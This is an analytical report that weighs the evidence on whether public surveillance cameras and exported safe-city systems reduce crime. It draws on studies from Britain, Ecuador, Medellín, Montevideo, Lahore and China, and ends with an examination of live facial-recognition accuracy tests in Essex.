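Active monitoring was associated with a 15% reduction in crime. Passive systems, which only record, were associated with almost no reduction, and their 95% confidence interval is narrow enough to make a large benefit unlikely. This fits the idea that cameras deter crime when someone can act on what they show.

However, this comparison is between studies, and the actively monitored schemes differed in other ways. Of the 34 British evaluations, 30 covered actively monitored systems and none covered a passive one, so the gap partly reflects whatever else makes British results better. Live monitoring is also not always necessary. One American study in Alexandrie's review found about 30% less property crime on streets where nobody was monitoring the cameras live.

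Monitoring cameras also does little if operators cannot get the police to respond. Gill and Spriggs found that some of the English schemes they studied had control rooms with no direct line to the police. Operators who saw a crime happening could only call the public emergency number, where their calls got no priority. Other schemes had mounted cameras too high, or had chosen positions in winter where leaves blocked the view by summer.

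The clearest evidence on police response comes from Newark, New Jersey. Police there took enforcement action at the scene in 33.1% of cases where camera operators spotted a crime in progress, compared with 17.0% of emergency calls from the public, according to *Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology* (Piza, 2026), a paper for the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank. The difference was not significant for violent crime. Operators may also have reported mainly the incidents they could see clearly, which would exaggerate the cameras' effect.

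Even doubling enforcement does little to deter crime if operators notice few crimes. Suppose 1,000 street crimes a year happen in view of a city's cameras and operators notice 50. At Newark's rates, the police would act on the spot in about 17 of those 50 cases instead of eight or nine. An offender's overall chance of capture would rise by less than one percentage point. Such a small increase may explain why Newark's cameras did not significantly change most measures of crime, a result reported by CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes.

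Newark's police and researchers then tried to improve how police responded to what the cameras showed. *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* (Piza, Caplan and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomised trial in which an extra operator watched selected cameras and two patrol cars responded only to what that operator saw. Violent crime and disorder fell. All the sites already had cameras, so the trial shows the effect of adding an operator and two cars to a camera network, not the effect of the network alone.

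The same caution applies to the 34% reduction in schemes that combined cameras with several other measures. Those measures included better lighting, fencing, security guards and police operations, some of which cut crime by themselves, so nobody can tell how much of the reduction came from the cameras. All six car park schemes in the 2008 review also had other measures such as lighting or guards, so some of the same studies probably raise both the car park average and the average for combined schemes.

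Cameras can also help police solve crimes, which is the benefit Huawei's defenders in Kenya emphasise. The evidence for this is more limited, and the gains look small. Wheeler, in *CCTV and clearance rates paper published*, gives the example of a case with a 10% chance of being solved without a camera nearby and a 12% chance with one. Most of the improvement was in theft cases. Piza reports larger benefits on railways, where cameras raise the share of cases that police solve, and inconsistent benefits in other public places.

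### Evaluations since 2019

Piza counts 12 controlled evaluations published after the 2019 review. Six found significant reductions in crime, and in four of those the police or city had paired the cameras with other measures, such as directed patrols or better lighting and signs. Two studies tested cameras combined only with another police technology, either number-plate readers or gunshot detectors, and neither found a significant reduction. That is discouraging for a package sold as a way to link several surveillance technologies, although two studies are too few to settle the matter. The 2019 reviewers had already suggested that extra operators or patrol officers might be a better use of money than gunshot detectors.

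The six studies without a significant result do not show that cameras failed in those places. Every study has a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change it would probably detect. A simple study with 760 crimes in each of its four counts would have an 80% chance of detecting an 18% cut in crime, or a cut of about 24% with Welsh and Farrington's allowance for extra variation. It would usually miss a true 13% cut. Several of the newer evaluations use more elaborate designs, but six significant results out of 12 is still roughly what one would expect if cameras had a modest average effect.

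### Why some assessors have low confidence in the average

Assessors disagree sharply about the 2019 review by Piza and colleagues. The College of Policing calls its evidence of impact "very strong", and the McMaster Health Forum in Canada scored it 8 out of 11 on AMSTAR, a checklist for judging systematic reviews. Gaffney and colleagues, using a modified version of the newer AMSTAR 2, rated it "low", as did 3ie, an organisation that catalogues impact evaluations.

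A low rating reflects how the review was done and reported. It does not show that cameras fail. Gaffney and colleagues praised the thorough search but criticised the review for not saying whether two people had screened the studies independently, not including a table describing each study, and not declaring whether the reviewers had conflicts of interest. The review also mixed randomised and non-randomised studies without showing how many of each went into each average.

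Their most serious complaint is that the reviewers did not assess the risk of bias in each study. Because the weights depend on the number of crimes, a large study with a poorly matched comparison area can count for more than a small, careful one. The obvious danger is regression to the mean, which Welsh and Farrington acknowledged few of the studies in their edition had tried to control for. The choice of sites could also have biased some results against the cameras.

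Publication bias is less of a worry because, according to the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *CCTV surveillance found to be a key tool in crime prevention*, more than half the studies came from outside the published literature, where disappointing results are less likely to be left out.

Displacement of crime to nearby areas is harder to judge, because a proper test needs both an adjacent area and a separate comparison area further away, and few of the studies in the 2008 review had both. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* reports that six of the 50 studies that looked for displacement found it, while 15 found that crime also fell nearby.

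### Would the results hold in importing countries?

The 76 studies come from nine countries, all rich today. Britain has 34, the United States 24, Canada six, Sweden four, South Korea three and Poland two, with one each from Norway, Spain and Australia. None come from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia, regions that include many of the main customers for exported systems. One of the 80 qualifying studies was from Turkey, but it was apparently among the four that the reviewers could not combine. The search for newer studies covered only work in English, but it is still odd that the 76 include none from Colombia or Uruguay, because Alexandrie had found English-language studies of cameras in both.

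*The internationalisation of cctv surveillance* (2022), by the same team, compares the results of 162 evaluations by country. The team again found modest but significant reductions, with effects that varied by country. The evaluations span nearly five decades, but the team describes them as covering "many industrialised countries", so they do little to fill the gap.

Results vary widely even among rich countries. The 2008 review found a 19% reduction in Britain, which the reviewers attributed largely to car parks, and none in the seven studies from elsewhere. The 2019 review found an average reduction of 21% in Britain. If all 76 of its studies had equal weight, the 42 from other countries would need to average only about 5% to produce the overall result. A buyer in Lagos or Islamabad has no particular reason to expect the British figure.

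There are several reasons to expect smaller reductions from city-wide systems. The schemes that worked best had cameras covering nearly the whole site, and greater coverage went with larger reductions. A few thousand cameras cannot cover nearly all of a large city. Vehicle crime, one of the offences that cameras reduce most reliably, may also be a small share of crime. Nairobi's police recorded 189 vehicle thefts in 2015, out of 4,383 crimes, so even a large fall in car theft would barely change the total. Cameras also have to work, and a parliamentary committee found that half of Islamabad's did not.

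Exported systems could also reduce crime more than the British studies suggest. Some of the street reductions of 24% to 28% in Alexandrie's review come from Latin American cities, which are closer to the typical buyer than Cambridge is. A safe city system also includes police radios and a dispatch centre, which many of the English control rooms lacked. In a city that has had almost no way of directing patrols to a crime in progress, such a system could bring a larger improvement than cameras alone did in Britain. But the city still needs patrols to send, and the College of Policing notes that none of the studies tested the mechanisms by which cameras are supposed to work, so nobody can calculate how much of the effect would carry over to a city with different crimes, police and streets.

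Two other differences affect buyers in any country. The studies followed crime for an average of about 17 months after installation, much less than the life of a typical loan, and Hartlepool's results suggest that the benefit can fade. Most schemes in the 2008 review also used analogue cameras monitored by human operators. Alexandrie suggests that sharper digital images may have made cameras more effective since then, but a pooled average for these mostly analogue schemes does not measure what face matching or behaviour alerts would add.

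## Studies of city and national camera networks in Latin America, Pakistan and China

The 2019 average excludes most countries that buy exported systems, but researchers have studied some of those countries' networks individually. Economists studying Ecuador; Medellín, Colombia; and Montevideo, Uruguay, estimate that cameras cut recorded crime by 12% to 20%, close to the pooled 13%. Their papers do not name the equipment suppliers, so the results apply to police cameras in those places but not to any particular seller's products. In Lahore, Pakistan, Huawei's role is well documented, but the crime figures are very unreliable.

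### Ecuador

Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez divided the areas around Ecuador's police cameras into 418,021 cells of 100 by 100 metres and counted the property crimes that police recorded in each cell each month from January 2014 to August 2019. In cells with a camera, recorded crime fell by 33% relative to cells more than 500 metres from any camera. The fall was 27% in cells up to 100 metres away, 15% at 100 to 200 metres and 4% at 200 to 300 metres, the limit of the cameras' view. This pattern is consistent with deterrence. The main method gives an overall fall of 20% within 300 metres, while two other estimators, designed for programmes that reach different places at different times, give falls of 28% and 29%.

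Emergency calls about property crime fell by only 9% in the camera cells. The gap between the two measures comes mostly from one type of crime.

| Target of the crime | Change in police reports | Change in emergency calls |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | −44% | −33% |
| Businesses | −42% | −52% |
| Vehicles | −37% | −28% |
| People in the street | −25% | +12% |
| All property crime | −33% | −9% |

Calls and reports show fairly similar patterns for crimes against homes, shops and cars, but they differ for street robbery, the crime that street cameras should be best placed to deter. Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez suspect that a visible camera prompts more victims to call. If they are right, street robbery fell and the extra calls masked the drop. Otherwise, robbery may not have fallen, and victims may just have become less likely to file a report. They plan to test this by checking whether calls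 rose relative to reports after the cameras were installed.

The data may also explain some of the gap. The call records start in 2016, two years after the crime reports, so they capture the effect of fewer installations. Most callers use mobile phones, which the system locates only roughly, and this blurs differences between neighboring blocks.

Calls about public order, such as disturbances, fell by 58% in camera cells. Calls about violence fell by 5%, which was not statistically significant. The older studies similarly found that cameras do little about violence.

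The evidence for long-run effects is much weaker. By the seventh year after installation, the estimated fall in crime in camera cells is 130% of the original level. Crime cannot fall below zero, so this estimate makes sense only if crime there would otherwise have risen by at least 30%. Any camera that had been up for more than six years by August 2019 was also installed before the crime data begin in 2014, so the estimate for those cameras has no pre-installation crime level for comparison.

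Results also varied between cities. Recorded crime within 500 metres of a camera fell by 27% in Loja, 10% in Quito and 5% in Guayaquil, and rose by 3% in Ambato. The effects were statistically significant only in the poorer half of the parishes, Ecuador's smallest administrative areas.

### How much crime moved in Ecuador

Recorded crime rose by 10% in cells 300 to 400 metres from a camera and by 31% in cells 400 to 500 metres away. These percentages are high partly because those cells had little crime to begin with, so the absolute numbers matter more.

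For a single camera with no others nearby, the total change in crime is the sum, over the rings around the camera, of the change per cell multiplied by the number of cells in the ring. The number of cells depends on how one measures distance, so the table gives two totals. The first counts a cell only if its centre lies in the ring, and the second counts it if any part does. All changes are in recorded crimes per month.

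| Distance from camera | Change per cell | Cells (by centre) | Total change | Cells (any part) | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's own cell | −0.0305 | 1 | −0.031 | 1 | −0.031 |
| Up to 100 m | −0.0129 | 2.1 | −0.028 | 7.1 | −0.092 |
| 100–200 m | −0.0042 | 9.4 | −0.040 | 13.4 | −0.056 |
| 200–300 m | −0.0008 | 15.7 | −0.013 | 19.7 | −0.016 |
| 300–400 m | +0.0012 | 22.0 | +0.026 | 26.0 | +0.031 |
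| 400–500 m | +0.0022 | 28.3 | +0.062 | 32.3 | +0.071 |
| Net | | | −0.022 | | −0.093 |

On the first count, a camera prevents 0.11 crimes a month within 300 metres, but 0.09 more crimes happen further out, which cancels about four-fifths of the benefit. On the second count, the figures are 0.19 and 0.10, so about half is cancelled. The second count is probably closer to what the researchers did, because on the first, 4,204 cameras could prevent at most about 460 crimes a month even if no crime moved, and the paper reports a net fall of 490.

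Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez estimate that the whole network cut recorded property crime within 500 metres of a camera by 12.6%, or about 5,900 crimes a year, which is much more favourable than either sum. The totals differ because most cameras stand near other cameras, and the researchers assign each cell to its nearest one. A cell 400 metres from one camera and 150 metres from another therefore counts as a watched cell, and crime there falls. The paper's averages imply that each camera has about 24 cells within 300 metres and only 19 between 300 and 500 metres, instead of the 41 and 58 that a lone camera would have. Across the network, that works out at roughly 620 fewer crimes a month near the cameras and 140 more further out, so displaced crime offsets only about a fifth of the reduction.

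So a dense network looks much better than scattered cameras, and the paper has some direct evidence for this. Around the 984 cameras that never had another within 500 metres, recorded crime fell by 8% inside 300 metres and rose by 11% between 300 and 500 metres. The fall and the rise almost cancel out when multiplied by the number of cells, on either way of counting, but the estimates are imprecise enough to allow a net fall of a few per cent. These cameras may also have achieved less because they are in quieter places.

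A dense network could also push thieves further than 500 metres, into the cells used for comparison. The estimated rise in crime is larger at 400 to 500 metres than at 300 to 400, so it shows no sign of fading at the edge of the study's rings. If displaced thieves added 0.0012 crimes a month to each comparison cell, as much as the estimated rise at 300 to 400 metres, the network's true net effect would be about zero. Nobody has shown that this happened, and thieves probably prefer to stay near places they know, but the 12.6% figure depends on the assumption that they did not go further than 500 metres.

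### Medellín

In early 2013, Medellín chose 587 sites for new cameras without ranking them. It installed cameras at 448 of them between May 2013 and April 2015, in an order that depended largely on permits, trees, and power and internet connections, and left the other 139 until 2018. *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, 2020) used this delay to compare areas that already had a camera with areas around chosen sites that did not have one yet. Because the city picked all the sites in the same way, regression to the mean should have affected both groups about equally.

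The study used 22,571 cells of 70 by 70 metres and police records of theft, robbery, assault and homicide from January 2012. Recorded crime fell by 19% in cells within 120 metres of a camera, about as far as the operators could see clearly, and by 26% within 60 metres. Property crime fell by 17% and violent crime by 26%, a better result for violence than most older studies found. Before installation, crime had moved in parallel in the cells near cameras and the comparison cells.

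The cameras had this effect with very little monitoring. Twelve operators worked each shift, and the city hired no more as the network grew, so the number of cameras per operator rose from 32 to 69. Arrests within 120 metres did not change significantly, and within 60 metres they fell by 11%. Gómez and colleagues conclude that the cameras deterred offenders and did not help police catch them. They are probably right about the main effect, but recorded crime within 60 metres fell by more than arrests did. Arrests per recorded crime therefore rose by about 20%, so the cameras may also have helped police a little.

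Gómez and colleagues found no displacement between 120 and 300 metres from a camera, but they warn that the test is weak because displaced crimes are spread thinly over many cells. A lone camera has about nine cells within 120 metres and 48 between 120 and 300. To cancel the benefit, monthly crime would have to rise by 0.0022 in each outer cell. The top of the study's 95% range for that rise is about 0.0014, so complete displacement within 300 metres is unlikely, but as much as two-thirds of the reduction near the camera could be crime that moved to the outer cells.

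In Medellín, crime that moved more than 300 metres would have been counted in the comparison cells. In Ecuador, recorded crime rose at distances of 300 to 500 metres. Medellín's cameras have a shorter range, so thieves there would not need to go as far to avoid them, but if they did, the Medellín result would be less certain.

The police could also map only about 75% of the recorded crimes. Gómez and colleagues compared mapped crimes with all recorded crimes in each district and month. The two matched closely, so the unmapped crimes probably did not create the result.

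Each camera cost about US$10,000. Gómez and colleagues estimate that this sum would prevent 0.68 crimes over five years if spent on a camera, or 0.74 if spent on extra police patrols at crime hot spots. This seems to understate the camera's benefit, because the 0.68 counts only the crimes prevented in a single 70-metre cell. With nine cells in range, the figure would be about six, before subtracting any overlap with other cameras. But their calculation also leaves out the cost of operators and maintenance, which becomes important when cameras start to fail.

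### Montevideo

Uruguay's interior ministry began installing cameras in Montevideo in 2013. By the end of 2014 they covered 277 of the city's 10,868 street segments, and a control room with more than 100 employees watched them continuously. *Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime* (Munyo and Rossi, 2018) used 273,700 recorded offences to compare monitored streets with streets that got cameras later. Recorded crime on the monitored streets fell by 19% relative to those streets, and by 30% relative to all other streets in the city.

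Theft and robbery accounted for the fall. Assault and domestic violence, which the police regard as mostly indoor crimes, did not change. This suggests that the fall was not merely a result of police recording crime less carefully on those streets, which would probably have reduced the figures for indoor offences too. Crime fell in the first month after installation, too soon for many arrests and convictions to have reduced the number of offenders at large.

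The main weakness is that the police also sent continuous patrols to the same areas. Officials told Munyo and Rossi that the patrols did not follow the installation date of each camera, but they had no patrol data to check this. They say their estimate covers the combined effect of cameras and extra police. A city that bought the cameras without adding patrols might get a smaller effect.

Munyo and Rossi also compared Montevideo's police districts with 18 districts in the rest of the country. Recorded theft and robbery fell by 20% in the ten Montevideo districts that got cameras and by 18% in the 14 that did not. They interpret the second fall as a benefit that spread from the cameras, but the number of crimes involved makes that hard to believe. The 18% fall amounts to about 33 crimes a month in each of the 14 districts, or 467 a month in total. The 277 monitored streets had only about 330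 thefts and robberies a month before the cameras arrived, so the cameras would have had to prevent more crime in other districts than had occurred on the streets they monitored.

A more likely explanation is police reform. In the same years, the government raised police pay, hired officers, upgraded equipment and signed a cooperation agreement with the New York Police Department. If these changes helped the capital more than the rest of the country, the comparison between districts measures the effect of the reforms as well as the cameras. The 19% estimate from streets within the city is safer. It also largely avoids the problem that the busy streets chosen for cameras differ from ordinary ones.

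Munyo and Rossi put the programme's cost at US$350,000 and the cost of each prevented offence at US$830, about a fifth of what Uruguay spends per reported crime. The total is supposed to include cameras, software and police. Even if all of it went to control-room staff, it would come to less than US$3,500 per employee, so it almost certainly leaves out most of the running costs.

### Lahore's official figures

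The government launched Lahore's Safe City system in January 2018 at a cost of US$150 million, with Huawei as the main partner, according to *Use of Technology to Fight Crimes in Lahore and Karachi* (2024) by Feroze, a Pakistani civil servant. The British engineering firm Arup says in *The Lahore Safe City project* that it designed the system, with 8,000 cameras and 400 monitoring staff. Digital Rights Monitor, a Pakistani news site, reports that the Lahore and Islamabad systems inspired more than a dozen similar projects across the country, though few have gone ahead.

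In January 2021, *Advanced surveillance keeps crime at bay in Lahore* (Ilyas, 2021) reported a claim by unnamed police sources that the cameras had cut the city's crime rate by 50%. The sources gave no period, baseline or type of crime. The following month, Ali's *A blurred image* reported that total crime recorded by the city police had risen slightly, from about 82,400 cases in 2018 to 84,000 in 2019. The table gives Feroze's street crime figures for Lahore and for Karachi, which had about 2,000 police cameras but no safe city system.

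| Year | Lahore: registered street crimes | Karachi: registered street crimes | Lahore: cases with Safe City footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,768 | 17,399 | – |
| 2018 | 3,577 | 17,421 | 455 |
| 2019 | 4,220 | 21,258 | 575 |
| 2020 | 4,038 | 23,804 | 557 |
| 2021 | 14,751 | 29,173 | 884 |
| 2022 | 23,762 | 33,503 | 2,097 |
| 2023 | 35,573 | 35,689 | 2,596 |

The police registered 46% more street crimes in 2020 than in 2017, the last year before the system opened, so these counts do not support the 50% claim. They also cannot support Feroze's conclusion that the system had no impact on street crime. Feroze points out that officers are reluctant to register cases because their superiors judge them by their annual crime figures. Registered street crime rose by 265% in 2021 alone. Most of that increase probably came from police registering a larger share of crimes, since street crime itself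 is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled in a year.

A victim survey suggests that police registers leave out many crimes. Dawn's *Urban crime* describes the survey, which found that one in eight Lahore residents was a victim of theft, robbery, burglary, assault or a similar crime, or of an attempt, in 2016. Lahore has about 11 million people, so this implies at least several hundred thousand victims. The police registered 4,043 street crimes that year. If officers registered a few more of every hundred crimes, the increase in recorded crime would be larger than any effect the cameras could have had.

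The more recent 74% claim dates from 12 March 2026, when the Punjab Safe Cities Authority, which runs the system, credited cameras and AI-based surveillance with a fall of that size. Pakistan's state news agency, APP, reported the claim in *PSCA system, smart policing reduce crime rate in Lahore by 74pc* (2026). The authority compared 4,272 cases in January 2025 with 1,108 in February 2026. It did not explain why it chose different months or offer a comparison area. Its spokesperson also credited the Lahore police and another police unit, the Crime Control Department, so the authority did not attribute the whole fall to technology.

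The January 2025 baseline of 4,272 cases is doubtful. The Express Tribune's *Crime rate drops in Lahore, claims report* (2025) gave an official total of 4,686 property-related cases for January and February 2025 together. If both figures count the same offences, February had only about 400 cases, compared with 4,272 in January and 4,522 in March. They probably count different things. If January had half of the two-month total, the fall from January 2025 to February 2026 would be 53%.

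Crime in Lahore seems to have fallen. The newspaper Dawn reported official September totals of 6,941 cases in 2023, 3,146 in 2024 and 1,279 in 2025. Emergency calls about crime also fell by a third, from 76,710 in the first nine months of 2023 to 51,352 in the same months of 2024. Victims make these calls before police decide whether to register a case, so the calls are better evidence than the registers. But the camera system had been running since 2018, and a third of its cameras were not working on 1 June 2024, in the middle of the decline, so something else must have contributed.

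### Broken cameras and unwatched screens in Lahore

Officials have admitted for years that many of the cameras do not work. The authority told Ilyas in January 2021 that about 1,500 of the 8,000 were out of order. In September 2022 its chief operating officer, Kamran Khan, put the number at about 2,000 (Ilyas, 2022, *Two years on, safe city cameras still inoperative*). By June 2024 only 5,259 were working.

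Khan said that the company responsible for maintenance had reneged on a five-year agreement, while an unnamed official at the authority told Ali that Huawei often stopped work because the government paid late and in instalments. Both may be right. Either way, the city depended on one foreign supplier for repairs and had little in-house expertise to take over the work.

Nobody watched most of the working cameras either. Khan told Ali that the authority could monitor no more than 60 to 70 cameras at a time, less than 1% of the network. Malik (2022), in *Living under smart surveillance*, found about 600 officials working there, whose main job was to manage traffic and ticket drivers. If most of them spend most of their time on traffic, the system is a poor test of whether active monitoring reduces crime.

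Footage can still help after a crime. The number of street crime cases in which the authority supplied footage rose from 455 in 2018 to 2,596 in 2023. Feroze stresses that these cases fell from 13% to 7% of registered cases, but that was because the police registered ten times as many cases. The rise in the number of cases with footage is probably the best evidence that the system became more useful to investigators. The number of these cases that ended in a conviction would be better evidence.

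Many investigators never ask for footage. When Feroze asked 100 of them why, 42% blamed their workload, 28% the authority's procedures, 13% broken cameras and 9% a lack of coverage. To get a recording, an officer had to visit the centre, hand in their phone, submit the case papers and wait for a CD. Lahore had 2,134 investigators for 365,330 cases in 2023, or 171 cases each. That left about two days per case, so an officer may reasonably have decided not to spend one at the Safe City office.

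Tariq and colleagues (2024) describe their study as the first in Pakistan to evaluate the effect of surveillance cameras on crime. They used calls to Lahore's emergency number, 15, instead of the registers, and analysed them as an interrupted time series. Street crime fell significantly in the short run but not in the long run. They suggest that the city may have used the technology badly, or that cameras on a few major roads were not enough.

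The result fits what is known about the system. Thieves might have avoided the cameras at first and then learned that few people were watching, or the effect might have faded as the cameras broke. But the study has no comparison city, so the cameras may not have caused the early fall. The Safe City centre also took over answering the emergency calls, which may have changed how staff logged them. Researchers could test this by checking whether calls about fires or medical emergencies, which cameras do not prevent, changed at the same time.

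Police also told both Ilyas and Malik that crime had risen in parts of Lahore without cameras, mainly the outskirts, and Malik reports that it had not risen in areas with cameras. No published figures support this. Even if it is true, it wouldn't show that the cameras reduced crime overall, because the outskirts are growing fastest and some of the thieves there may have come from the streets with cameras.

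### China

Gómez and colleagues cite a forecast that China, the largest exporter of these systems, would have more than 500 million surveillance cameras by the end of 2020. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*, a study of China, measures how safe people feel, not crime. The researchers combined government records of camera purchases from 2013 to 2017 with a national household survey. They estimate that a 10% rise in camera spending per person raised residents' perceived safety by 0.2 units.

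Feeling safer is a real benefit, and may be the one governments care about most, but surveys of it are a poor substitute for crime data. People who see a new camera may feel safer whether or not it deters anyone. Sellers sometimes present satisfaction figures next to crime figures, as Huawei did for its unnamed city, but one can change without the other.

The effect of cameras on crime in China is hard to measure because cities choose how much to spend on them, and those that spend heavily may be richer or more worried about crime. One solution is an instrument, something that leads a city to buy more cameras but has no other connection with crime. A local camera manufacturer might serve, if cities tend to buy from nearby companies. But a successful factory also brings jobs and tax revenue, which could reduce crime or pay for more police, and the estimate would then include the factory's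 effect on crime as well as the cameras' effect.

The other problem is the source of the crime figures. Police records come from the institution that operates the cameras and is accountable for the results. Court judgments are an alternative, but they cover only cases that police solve. If cameras help police solve more thefts, courts will convict more thieves, and crime will seem to rise where cameras work best.

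### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the researchers measured crime over areas of different sizes. In Ecuador, the same cameras cut recorded crime by 33% in their own cell, 20% within 300 metres and 13% within 500 metres. Medellín's 19% fall was measured within 120 metres, and at a similar distance the fall in Ecuador was just under 30%. A seller could truthfully quote the 33%, but it would greatly overstate the effect across a whole city.

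Counting crimes prevented removes some of this confusion. Based on the researchers' total, Ecuador's network prevented about 1.4 recorded crimes per camera per year. In Medellín the figure is up to about 1.3, if the cameras' ranges do not overlap. These figures are surprisingly close, given that they come from different countries, grids and police records. Montevideo's figure is about four per monitored street, but a street can have several cameras, and Montevideo also had the patrols.

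The researchers also made different assumptions about where displaced thieves go. In Ecuador they looked for them up to 500 metres away and in Medellín up to 300 metres, while the comparison between streets in Montevideo assumes that the rest of the city is unaffected. If thieves move, some of them end up in each study's comparison area. The estimates from Medellín and Montevideo also overlap with the evidence in Alexandrie's 2017 review, so they are not entirely new evidence to add to that review's 24% to 28%. Munyo and Rossi cite an earlier version of the Medellín study, which found a fall of 24%, five points more than the later version.

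Lahore differs from the others mostly in what happened after installation. The three Latin American studies follow networks as they grew, mainly in their first years. In Lahore, repair funding came late, the supplier stopped work and the city spread beyond the cameras. A reduction of 1.4 crimes per camera per year adds up to much less if the camera works for only three years.

AI had little to do with most of these results. Only a small number of Ecuador's cameras could recognise faces. Medellín relied on 12 operators per shift, and Montevideo on its control room and patrols. Lahore had 600 facial recognition cameras, but in late 2024 Feroze reported that the planned AI tools for analysing crime patterns and predicting crime were still not in place. China is now equipping millions of older cameras with computer vision and language models from Hikvision and Huawei, which can flag behaviour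 and let police search video with a typed description, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. Such software would clearly be useful to a city with 8,000 cameras and staff to watch 70. But in Medellín crime fell while each operator had more than twice as many screens to cover, so much of the benefit may come from people seeing the cameras, an effect that software cannot increase much.

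## Facial recognition: accuracy tests, arrests and crime rates

The best evidence on face-matching software comes from Britain, where police forces use imported products and publish more about them than most buyers do. Essex Police use software from Corsight, an Israeli company, and London's Metropolitan Police use software from Japan's NEC.

Three claims about live facial recognition need separate evidence: that the software matches faces correctly, that police arrest wanted people with its help, and that crime falls. Promoters tend to combine them. But accurate software leads to no arrests if no wanted person walks past the camera, and a hundred arrests may leave the crime rate unchanged if police would have caught the same people at home a week later.

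### The two rates and the threshold

For every face on the watchlist, the software scores how similar it is to the passer-by's. If the best score reaches a threshold that the police have set, an operator gets an alert and compares the two pictures, and officers nearby decide whether to stop the person. Describing the accuracy of this process takes two numbers:

true positive identification rate = correct alerts ÷ passes by people on the watchlist

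false positive identification rate = false alerts ÷ passes by people not on the watchlist

Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so police who want to wrongly stop fewer passers-by will miss more suspects. A threshold value is also meaningful for only one product. Essex Police once said they would set theirs at 0.6 or above, a figure that campaigners traced to a test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

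The false positive rate also depends on the length of the watchlist, because each added face is another possible false match. As long as the rate is low, a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts. The false positive rate a seller quotes is therefore incomplete without the list size.

### The laboratory test

In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, published *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*. Its staff replayed video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The crowds included 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, who had walked past the cameras about ten times each, 3,988 times in all.

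The laboratory measured correct matches by adding the volunteers' photographs to a watchlist of about 180,000 police custody pictures. It measured false matches by removing those photographs and counting how often the software still matched a volunteer to somebody on the list.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False alerts in 3,988 passes | False positive rate, 180,000 faces | Expected with 18,000 faces | Expected with 1,800 faces |
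|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0.00% | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

Essex uses a threshold of 55, and the headline results of 89% and 0.017% are for that setting with a list of 18,000 faces. Nobody tested the software on a list of that size. The laboratory measured 0.17% with the full list and divided by ten, which is a reasonable approximation, but the 0.17% is based on seven false alerts. Its standard error is 0.13 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be twice as high, or much lower.

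The seven alerts came from three people. The laboratory's averages for each demographic group imply that five of the seven came from one Black woman, whom the software matched to a stranger on half of her ten walks. So false alerts fall repeatedly on people who happen to resemble someone on the list. That is a rare nuisance if the camera is on a police van that visits once a month, but a permanent camera on the woman's way to work could flag her every other day until somebody corrected the list.

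The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With only three people flagged, the test was unlikely to detect a difference in false alerts unless it was extremely large. At lower thresholds, where there are enough false alerts to compare, the differences are very large. At a threshold of 40 with the full list, the software wrongly flagged Black women on 10.2% of their walks and white women on 0.24%. The gap probably persists at 55, but false alerts are too rare there for a test of this size to measure it.

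This could matter more in Lagos than in Essex. The laboratory's list had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, while nearly every face on a Nigerian police watchlist would be Black. Because software mostly confuses people with others who look like them, a Black passer-by in Lagos might have up to three times as many people to be mistaken for as on the laboratory's list.

### The street test

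Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the same company's software in live use. In February 2025, 188 actors of different ages, sexes and ethnicities walked past marked police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were running. At a threshold of 55, the software identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist, Biometric Update reports. Incorrect identifications were extremely rare. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports six, four of them involving Black people.

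Different test conditions may explain why one test found 89% and the other 51%. The 2022 videos were filmed on bright, sunny days. The laboratory's volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached, and their watchlist photographs were custody-style portraits taken the same day. Even so, the true positive rate ranged from 84% to 93% between deployments. Chelmsford in February may have been harder, with worse light and more hats and scarves. The software may also have differed, since the tests took place months apart. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the independent committee that advises Essex's public services on data projects told the police to bring the two research teams together and ask them to explain the gap.

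Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, describes a deployment in Southend, Essex, in October 2024 that scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322 people. At a threshold of 55, the software produced five alerts, one of them false. Staff later replayed the footage at a threshold of 40 and got nine. The four extra people looked like people on the list, though staff couldn't be sure. If they were, the live system had detected four of at least eight, which fits the Cambridge figure much better than the laboratory's. By the laboratory's measurements, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 should raise the true positive rate only from 89% to 95%. But by the same measurements, a threshold of 40 should produce about eight false alerts with a crowd and list of that size, so the extra four may have been false matches.

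The gap between the tests affects which threshold the police should choose. The Cambridge researchers recommended a lower one. Paul Taylor, the police service's chief scientific adviser, used the laboratory's results to advise that lowering it to 51 would add only 1.7 percentage points to the true positive rate and 0.23 points to the false positive rate. The false positive increase is for the full list of 180,000. With a list of 2,000, the average in Essex, this would be about 25 more false alerts per million passers-by. Essex stayed at 55, which is sensible if the true positive rate at that threshold is already 89%. But if the rate on the street is 51%, the police may be missing many people whom a lower threshold would find.

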